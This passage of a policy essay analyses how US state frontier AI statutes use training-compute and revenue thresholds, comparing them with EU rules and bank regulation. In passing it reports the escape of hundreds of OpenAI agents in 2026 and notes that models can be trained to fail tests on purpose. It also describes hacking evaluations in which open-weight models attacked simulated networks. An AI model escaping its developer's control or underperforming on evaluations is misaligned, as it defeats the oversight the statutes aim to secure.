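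How much expertise regulators need also depends on what the law requires them to do. A licensing agency has to judge every model before release, whereas under SB 53 developers publish their own documents and the attorney general can sue those who fail to. Storing a hundred extra reports takes no expertise, but recognizing a bad one does. States can also raise money for more expertise. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers a share of the regulator's costs. Toner and Fist hoped that a modest registry of models could develop into a more capable agency.

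### Compliance costs weigh more on small companies

Some compliance work costs about the same whatever the size of the company, such as writing the framework, setting up a process for reporting incidents and checking the documents with lawyers. If this work costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 6.7% for Company S, which has $30 million.

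The $2 million is an assumption, and nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with any of the three statutes. Research on regulation in general doesn't show a simple relationship between size and compliance costs. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of their wage bill American workplaces spent on regulatory compliance between 2002 and 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. Smaller workplaces may have had a lower share partly because many rules exempt small businesses, so the estimates don't show what would happen if a legislature removed an exemption.

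It may also make more sense to compare the $2 million cost with training spending than with revenue. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so $2 million would add 1.4%. A company that can pay for the run can probably find that much more, even if it has no revenue yet. For Company S, whose smaller run would have cost about $42 million, the share would be 4.8%. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier version of the bill, argues that early-stage start-ups couldn't afford to reach the compute threshold at all. On that view, the compute test already protected them and the revenue test was unnecessary.

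The cost argument becomes stronger if it also counts benefits, because the same spending can prevent more harm where more people use the product. Suppose the $2 million of work would prevent $1 million in expected harm at Company S but $20 million at a company with 20 times as many users. The work would then be worth doing only at the larger company, regardless of either company's revenue.

That reasoning works well for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less well for the harms these statutes address, because one person with one copy of a model might cause a catastrophe. It also doesn't justify S skipping its testing programme, which was worth more than it cost. At most, it shows that a legislature should require the test but spare S some of the paperwork. S also couldn't pay for most of the injury if it happened, which counts as a reason to regulate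 a company in the economist Steven Shavell's theory.

### Rules can entrench the companies that can afford them

Rules that are harder for small companies to follow may protect large ones from competition. Toner and Fist warned of regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and they saw the automatic exemption of smaller developers as an advantage of compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that their spending trigger, if set high enough, would let start-ups experiment freely and reduce pressure towards market concentration.

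Training costs are a much bigger barrier at the frontier than compliance costs. A newcomer that needs $139 million for computing won't usually fail because it lacks another $2 million for compliance. The industry was also divided over SB 53, so it's too simple to say that incumbents wanted the rules. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

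An exemption can also distort competition. By skipping its testing programme, Company S saves $400,000 that a more careful rival of the same size would have spent, and leaves other people to bear the risk. The saving gives S an advantage without improving its model. A rule that applied to both companies would remove that advantage.

The competition argument is strongest when applied to the future. Ball points out that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply, because the same amount of computing gets cheaper every year. Legislators added a $100 million cost test to SB 1047 to deal with this problem. The revenue test in SB 53 can serve the same purpose. If a training run of 10^26 operations one day costs $2 million, thousands of companies might be able to afford one, and the revenue test would keep most of them out of the upper tier. But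 the public would then face thousands of companies with models at least as capable as today's frontier models.

### Newsom's objection that size is not risk

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 and rejected the premise that regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation rather than the system's actual risks. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them.

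The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that the governor was sincere, since he would have been less likely to sign a bill that also covered smaller models. Mowshowitz is probably right about the politics, but that doesn't answer Newsom's objection. The two criticisms are also consistent, because a poor proxy for risk will usually miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones.

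A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue test that is even less related to a model's capabilities. Because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure instead of reasonable care, it does less damage when it covers a harmless model, but it does nothing more to address the dangerous models it doesn't cover.

An earlier draft of SB 53 required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if he found that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that this clause could have met Newsom's concern about smaller models. It might have helped, but the legislature would still have had to pass a new statute to bring those developers under the law. The final version doesn't include the clause, and the instructions for the Department of Technology's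 annual review don't direct it towards smaller models.

### What happened when Congress raised the threshold for banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial regulation as a field where the law sensibly treats companies differently by size. Silicon Valley Bank is a hard test of that comparison. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which stricter federal standards automatically apply to a bank from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Three years earlier, the bank's chief executive had urged Congress to raise it. The Federal Reserve could still decide which of the stricter standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and in 2019 it chose a lighter set for most of them.

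Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it below the automatic threshold. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and it failed the next morning. Federal authorities protected all of its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because they feared that the panic would spread through the banking system.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. It blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage basic risks from rising interest rates and from depositors who could leave quickly. It also found that its supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they found. It concluded that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had made effective oversight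 harder. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have fallen about 9% short of its required stock of easily sold assets in December 2022, which might have forced the bank to act sooner.

The higher threshold was therefore one cause among several, and supervisors who had found the problems might have failed to act under the old rules too. The case doesn't show that size limits are always a mistake, but it weakens the argument from banking, because size is a better guide to danger there than in AI. A bank with more deposits can usually do more damage if it fails, whereas a developer's revenue is a very poor guide to what someone could do with its model.

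Silicon Valley Bank also had much more oversight than an AI developer below the statutory thresholds. It had to meet capital requirements and answer to examiners, and the Federal Reserve could apply stricter standards to it without new legislation. The European Commission has a comparable power to move a smaller AI model into its upper tier. No official in California, New York or Illinois can do that under the frontier AI statutes.

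## How well do compute and revenue identify dangerous models?

No state official can move a dangerous model into the upper tier, so the statutes rely entirely on training compute and revenue to identify one. These limits would do little harm if nearly every dangerous model took more than 10^26 operations to train and came from a company with more than $500 million in revenue. That is roughly true in the first months after a new capability appears, but less so as other developers catch up. On most measures in 2026, they were catching up in well under a year.

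### Why compute became the standard test

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) connects compute to danger in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage, because they give more help to people who misuse them and because more people rely on them.

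The evidence is strongest for the first step, where researchers have found regular relationships known as scaling laws. The other two steps are less regular. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The danger of an ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

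They still prefer compute to the alternatives for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. It can therefore tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and protect the model's weights from theft during training. Tests of the finished model come too late for that. A cloud provider can also check the figure without seeing the model's design. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 operations, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. A developer would find it hard to hide a job of that size from the company renting out the chips.

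Compute is also hard to game in the short run. A developer could train its model to fail a particular test while keeping its other abilities, but a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and test results would determine which safeguards the law required. They add that tort law should not depend on compute thresholds. The three state statutes use the filter but leave out most of the second stage, because a large developer decides for itself which test results call for which safeguards.

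### Capability that the compute total misses

After the main training run, developers improve a model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler report estimates that these techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although the techniques usually added only about 1% to the compute used. With those figures, a model trained with 2×10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26 to 4×10^26, while its official compute total would barely change.

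Heim and Koessler suggested leaving this extra computing out of the total because it was so small. The states count it, which looks like the better choice now that leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models reason. But counting operations still gives an operation in reinforcement learning the same weight as one in the main run, even if it adds far more capability.

The statutes don't count the computing a model uses to answer a question. The user often decides how much of this computing to buy, long after the developer has totalled the model's training compute. In one simulated attack on a company network, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let each model use up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text). The models generally got further as they used more tokens, until they stalled. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated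 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

A developer can also save compute through distillation. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. The stronger model's training compute doesn't count towards the smaller one's total, and New York has dropped its separate test for distilled models.

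Outsiders can rarely tell how much distillation contributed to a model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. A regulator who wanted to test the allegation would need training records that Moonshot hasn't published.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

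Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is

t = log(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ log(r)

For a fall from 10^26 to 10^25, the first logarithm is 1 in base 10. If r is 3, the second is 0.477, and the fall takes about 2.1 years. If r is 6, it takes about 1.3 years.

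Researchers' estimates of r vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about three a year, but bases this on the price of running open models, not the compute used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. It finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable.

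The highest serious estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar method and then averages the results with weights the author chose by judgement. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, surveyed the field in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

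| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time from 10^26 to Company S's 3×10^25 | Who gives this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | *The Price of Progress* |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 8 months | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end |
| 10 times | 1 year | 6 months | Ho's best guess |
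| 60 times | 7 months | 3.5 months | MIRI |

The estimates vary so much partly because companies seldom publish their training compute, and researchers often have to fit a trend to a handful of models. One such trend implied an improvement of about 244 million times (5^12) a year. Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the estimates don't fully capture improvements in reinforcement learning, because there is too little public data on it.

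A small developer might also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a company with a modest budget will catch up more slowly. But the paper's experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, a hundred million times fewer than the statutory threshold, so they are weak evidence about a company like S.

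Even the slower estimates are a problem for a fixed threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If r is 3, the same capability needs a tenth of the operations after 2.1 years. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that AI chips double their performance per dollar in about the same time. Together, these changes would cut the cost to roughly $7 million. Company S could pay for that out of a year's revenue and would owe no duties under any of the three statutes.

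*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a threshold meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models, but that they couldn't do so forever. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, compute thresholds would probably stop working altogether.

### From o1-mini to Kimi K2.5

Ball and Ramakrishnan used OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, to argue against compute thresholds. Its strengths were mathematics and coding, so a defender of thresholds could dismiss it as too specialized, but newer models make that reply harder to defend.

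Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148.2, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the two are about equal. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8×10^24 operations and xAI trained Grok 4 with 5×10^26, 86 times as many. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but if xAI had used just enough to cross the statutory threshold, the ratio would still be 17.

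OpenAI's original GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1×10^25 operations, scored about 126 in March 2023. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher with little more than a quarter of the compute.

On these estimates, a compute test would have covered Grok 4 but not a later model that performed equally well. The European threshold of 10^25 would also have missed Kimi K2.5 unless the Commission designated it. Epoch's figure for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, is 6.6×10^25 operations, which is below 10^26. That estimate is also speculative, and the model would cross the threshold if the true figure were about 1.5 times as large. But if the estimate is right, the flagship model of one of the largest developers could fall outside the definition of a frontier model.

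Two models with equal general scores may differ in how much they know about pathogens or how well they can break into a computer, so a general score doesn't measure danger. The comparison still shows that the link between compute and capability can break down within seven months, even though that link is supposed to be stronger than the one between capability and risk.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

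The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, gives a rough idea of how long a capability stays with the leading developers. It doesn't measure company size, since large companies also release open weights. But once someone releases a capable open-weight model, a small company can modify it without paying for the original training run.

Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

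The real gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider than four months. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because developers tune them for the public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies, and poor hosting could make open-weight models look worse than they are.

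AISI tested hacking, which is closer to the harms the statutes address. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model that performed best was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

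AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI made little effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It cautions that open-weight developers might not match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April.

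A test of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, suggests that this caution was reasonable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but never ran arbitrary code on the target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models in hacking by six to seven months.

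Open-weight models are therefore still clearly behind, but a model can be dangerous without being among the best. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The evaluators took the success as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Epoch researchers also used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

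A gap of several months gives defenders useful time to repair their systems, but it is very short for a legislature that needs a year or more to pass a statute.

### The threshold will also cover too many models

The same threshold will increasingly cover models that pose little danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have produced between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations, and between 103 and 306 above the European threshold of 10^25 (both 90% intervals). The number of models above any fixed threshold is forecast to grow faster each year. When applied to 2020–2023, the same method produced intervals that included all the actual counts, but four years is a short record.

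These figures are for models, and one company can train several. If every developer with models above 10^26 operations had trained five of them, there would be between 9 and 30 such developers. The revenue test would probably remove some of them from the upper tier.

Many of the covered models will be far behind the best ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the largest training run will grow 25-fold in two years, and a model that only just passes 10^26 will be small by comparison. It may still be dangerous, since a competitor's better model doesn't make it less capable. But if equally capable models have been freely available for two years without causing serious harm, imposing a full set of duties on the next one achieves little.

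A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. In the same forecast, a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest one would apply to about 15 a year. But models would drop out of the law once they were overtaken, as they would under Toner and Fist's moving definition of the frontier.

Heim and Koessler see good reasons to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. They also see good reasons to raise it if existing models prove harmless or more small companies can afford to cross it. The officials who review California's definitions each year can recommend only one number at a time for a given duty, so they will have to choose between missing capable small models and covering harmless large ones. Legislators could reduce this tradeoff by attaching cheap duties, such as a basic misuse test, to a low threshold and expensive ones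 to a high threshold.

### Revenue as a sign of danger

Revenue is somewhat related to danger, because a company with high sales usually has many users and can pay for larger training runs. But the number of users matters less for the catastrophes the statutes cover, because one person might cause such a catastrophe.

Revenue is especially bad at identifying dangerous open-weight models. When a company sells access to a model, its sales roughly track how many people use it, but a company that gives its model away may earn nothing from a million downloads. It also can no longer monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. Judged by revenue, Company S looks less important than a competitor that sells access to the same model and can switch it off.

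Chinese developers show that revenue and capability are only loosely connected. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) found that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, although the revenue gap would suggest years. The comparison isn't exact, because the statutes count all of a company's revenue, not just its AI revenue, and some Chinese developers belong to very large groups.

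After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked for an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised against tests based on general measures of company size. It cited DeepSeek as a small company with a hugely influential model, and noted that even Anthropic and OpenAI could look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A size test can also catch an established company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Three months after the report appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, which includes a revenue test.

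Bommasani and colleagues say that a threshold should match the purpose of the rule, and that a test based on revenue or headcount may suit a rule meant to protect start-ups. SB 53's revenue test had that purpose, so it is at least partly consistent with their advice. The test becomes a problem if people treat the resulting list of large frontier developers as a list of the dangerous ones.

### What the incidents of 2026 say about size

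The best-known AI safety incidents of 2026 seem to support the statutes' focus on the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed problems with their models or agents that year, and all four are large in both compute and revenue. The most serious known case is probably the escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents in July.

Some of this is evidence that a developer's size matters. Few small companies could afford to run hundreds of advanced agents at once. The largest developers also have the strongest models first, often months before release, so they will usually be the first to find out what those models do when a safeguard fails.

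But these companies also do the most testing and publish the most about it. Suppose that five large developers have four incidents each in a year and disclose half of them, while 50 small developers have one each and together disclose 2%. The public would hear of ten incidents at large companies and one at a small company, although 50 of the 70 incidents happened at small ones. These numbers are invented, but nobody has the data to rule out a similar pattern.

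The statutes will add to the imbalance, because they penalize only large frontier developers for failing to report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues note that even mandatory reporting systems can miss many events, citing evidence of low compliance with rules for reporting vaccine reactions. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to regulate large developers, but they provide almost no evidence about whether exempting small ones is safe.

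### What else a statute could measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four groups, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's own properties, or its effect on the public. They also ask when someone can first measure each quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. For each of the main candidates, the table lists when someone can first measure it, how well it tracks danger, and the easiest way to avoid it.

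| What the law measures | How well it tracks danger | When the developer knows | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue or headcount | Poorly | Before training, from last year's accounts | Give the model away, or stay small |
| Training compute | Fairly well for models of the same generation, and worse as methods improve | Before training | Distil a stronger model, or use better methods |
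| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Best, if the tests are good | After at least some training | Don't test, or test badly |
| Number of users or other effects on the public | Well for widespread harms, poorly for a single attacker | After release | Release open weights and don't count downloads |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed research-spending trigger belongs in the first group, but part of the criticism does not apply to it because it does not count a company's other business.

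Capability tests measure what the law is meant to address, but they are also the easiest to evade, because a developer can choose not to run them. Bommasani and colleagues describe a related failure in New York City, where a law on automated hiring tools let employers decide whether it covered them. So few said it did that researchers coined the term "null compliance".

A legislature can remove developers' incentive to avoid testing by making the duty to test independent of any test result. In Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, compute triggers the test and the result triggers the safeguards. The weakness is that the compute threshold still determines who gets tested. Company S would reach the second stage with a threshold of 10^25 but not with one of 10^26.

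Outside testing is another option, and it works best on open-weight models because anyone can download and examine them. AISI could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without access to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's servers. But outsiders usually get an open-weight model only when everyone else does. If they then find something dangerous, they can warn potential victims and help them prepare, but the developer can't recall or fix the copies people have already downloaded.

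Bommasani and colleagues don't recommend relying on any single measure. They would use compute at most as a first filter, never alone, and they want a procedure for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold. Their example is the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission consider, besides compute, a model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model that the numerical thresholds miss. The Act could therefore cover a model like Kimi K2.5, provided that someone notices the danger in time.

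## Which dangerous models and developers are left uncovered?

No state official can move a dangerous model into the upper tier, so any model or developer that the statutory definitions miss stays outside it until a legislature changes them. The table applies those definitions to five kinds of developer.

| Developer | Example in late 2026 | Duties that remain under the frontier AI statutes | Other law most likely to reach it |
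|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory above 10^26 operations with little revenue | Possibly Safe Superintelligence | Basic transparency report on release, incident reports, truthful statements about catastrophic risk, no retaliation (California and Illinois) | EU upper-tier duties, once it releases a model there |
| Developer of a capable open-weight model below 10^26 | Moonshot AI, for Kimi K2.5 | None for that model, apart from whistleblower rules if it has also trained a frontier model | EU base duties, consumer protection law |
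| Company that modifies someone else's model | Airbnb | Unclear | Chatbot statutes, consumer protection law |
| Maker of a specialised biology model | Arc Institute, for Evo 2 | None | Criminal law on biological weapons |
| Frontier developer in its first year of high revenue | No clear example in public figures | Same as for the laboratory with little revenue | EU duties, consumer protection law |

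All five may also face negligence suits.

### A well-funded laboratory that sells little

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By the spring of 2025 the start-up had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. It doesn't publish its training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it has passed 10^26 operations. It could afford a training run of that size, which at the rental prices assumed earlier would cost less than 5% of the money it had raised.

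A developer that has passed the threshold but earns little is a frontier developer in the lower tier and owes only the duties in the table. It doesn't have to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The statute requires summaries of risk assessments only from large frontier developers, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them among the duties of every frontier developer.

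Even the basic transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, and giving evaluators access doesn't count. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Under that plan, it could train models for years and use them in its own research without publishing anything. Only large developers have to send summaries of risk assessments from such internal use to the state, even though a model can escape its developer's control without going on sale.

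California's whistleblower rules may also protect fewer people at such a laboratory than they seem to. They cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a company with no duty to assess that risk may not give anyone that job. Other employees can turn to the state's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report a breach of the law, and a lower-tier developer doesn't breach SB 53 by skipping safety testing.

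European law adds little before release, because its duties fall on providers that place a model on the European market. Consumer protection law also hardly applies to a model that has no consumers. The strictest outside check on an unreleased model may be securities law, which forbids the lab from misleading its investors.

A test based on spending or fundraising would cover this kind of company. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The California Attorney General has published the text of a proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*. Its measures of scale include raising more than $1 billion for AI development and spending more than $500 million a year on AI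 research. Safe Superintelligence would exceed the fundraising threshold threefold.

### An open-weight model below the threshold

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8×10^24 operations, well below the statutory threshold of 10^26. Moonshot's revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. If Moonshot later trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it will owe duties for that model, but Kimi K2.5 will still not be a frontier model.

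Company S is in the same position with its own open-weight model. This is probably the most important gap, because smaller models catch up with the frontier within months and nobody can recall released weights.

In the EU, the provider of an open-weight model like Kimi K2.5 has only the base duties unless the Commission places the model in the upper tier. None of the base duties requires testing the model for misuse.

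American consumer protection law has no compute or revenue threshold. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. If a developer advertised that its model refused to help with cyberattacks when it didn't, either could sue. But a developer that openly describes its model as untested deceives nobody, so regulators would have to make the harder case that the release was unfair. Criminal law mostly applies to the attacker. To convict the developer as an accomplice, prosecutors would generally have to prove that it meant to help with the crime, so carelessness isn't enough.

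### Incidents that developers may report

SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, but doesn't require them to. OpenAI, for example, could report an incident involving a small model below the threshold. The provision doesn't cover companies that have never trained a frontier model, such as Company S.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the statute. In the text that AGORA reproduces, every kind of critical safety incident involves a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, no incident involving a smaller model would qualify, and the clause would be meaningless. A court would presumably avoid that result by reading the clause to cover incidents that would have qualified if the model had been larger.

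The whistleblower chapter of the same statute avoids this problem by using its own definitions, which refer to foundation models generally. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company has no duty to report an incident involving that model.

A developer has some reasons to report voluntarily. The state exempts incident reports from public records requests, and an early warning might help other companies. But officials can share a report with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and the developer faces no penalty for not reporting. Members of the public can also submit reports, though they rarely know what happened inside a company.

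From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the statute doesn't require it to separate voluntary reports from compulsory ones, so readers may be unable to tell whether anyone has reported voluntarily.

### Does a company that modifies a model inherit its compute?

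Many companies build on models they didn't train. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose Airbnb took a model that somebody else had trained with 5×10^26 operations and fine-tuned it for customer service with 10^22 operations of its own. Airbnb earns far more than $500 million a year, so if the original compute counted toward its total, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it would have no obligations under SB 53.

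To decide whether a model is a frontier model, SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording doesn't require the same company to have done both, so the total for Airbnb's version would include the computing power another company used to train the original model. Curl thinks the statute seems to work this way.

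The argument against inheritance comes from the separate definition of a frontier developer, which covers someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb would have used a ten-thousandth of that amount, so it wouldn't be a frontier developer, even though its customer service model might be a frontier model. The rule about preceding models would still have a purpose, because it stops a developer from splitting its own training into stages and counting only the last one.

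The better reading seems to be that only the compute the modifier used counts. If the compute used to train the original model also counted, the words about what "the person has used" would add very little. Some AI companies also let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers, and thousands of those customers could become frontier developers after a few hours of work, which would fit poorly with the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. No court appears to have decided the question.

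But this reading makes evasion easier. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, but not their compute. One subsidiary could use 9×10^25 operations on the original training run and another could use 2×10^25 to finish the model, and neither would have used 10^26. A court might treat them as one developer, though the definition provides little basis for doing so.

This approach can also leave nobody responsible for a modified model. A small company could strip the safeguards from a frontier model and publish the result without a transparency report. If the altered model then caused a catastrophe, the original developer would have to report the incident only if it involved one of "its" frontier models, and the developer could argue that the altered model was no longer its own.

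Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The fallback deals with a problem Curl raises, that Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen. For a company that becomes a provider this way, the base duties cover only the modification, so it doesn't have to document somebody else's work.

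The EU's one-third ratio can produce the opposite result from California's threshold. A company that used 10^25 operations to retrain Kimi K2.5 would become a provider in the EU, because a third of the original compute is only 1.9×10^24. It would have no obligations in California on either reading, since the total would be only 1.6×10^25. If the company used the same amount to retrain a model trained with 5×10^26 operations, it would be far below a third and have no obligations as a provider in the EU, but it would be a frontier developer in California if the original model's compute carries over.

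Neither approach identifies dangerous modifications well, because removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission expected that few modifications would initially reach its threshold.

Curl proposes a compromise in which a modified model keeps its full compute total, but only companies with a substantial AI development business count as frontier developers. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He also suggests that a distilled model's total may need to include the compute of the stronger model it learned from. Both ideas would close gaps, but regulators would need training records that many developers don't publish, and somebody would have to decide when an AI business becomes substantial.

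Other statutes apply to the product regardless of who trained the model. California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content in conversations with minors, and it lets injured users sue. Character.AI, which Curl mentions as a company that could build on open-weight models, would still have that duty if it fine-tuned another company's model. But a chatbot statute doesn't address a modified model that helps with hacking or weapons.

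### A specialised biology model

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 with several partners in 2025, and anyone can download it. The model learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations or write new genetic sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, to make the model less useful for creating dangerous viruses.

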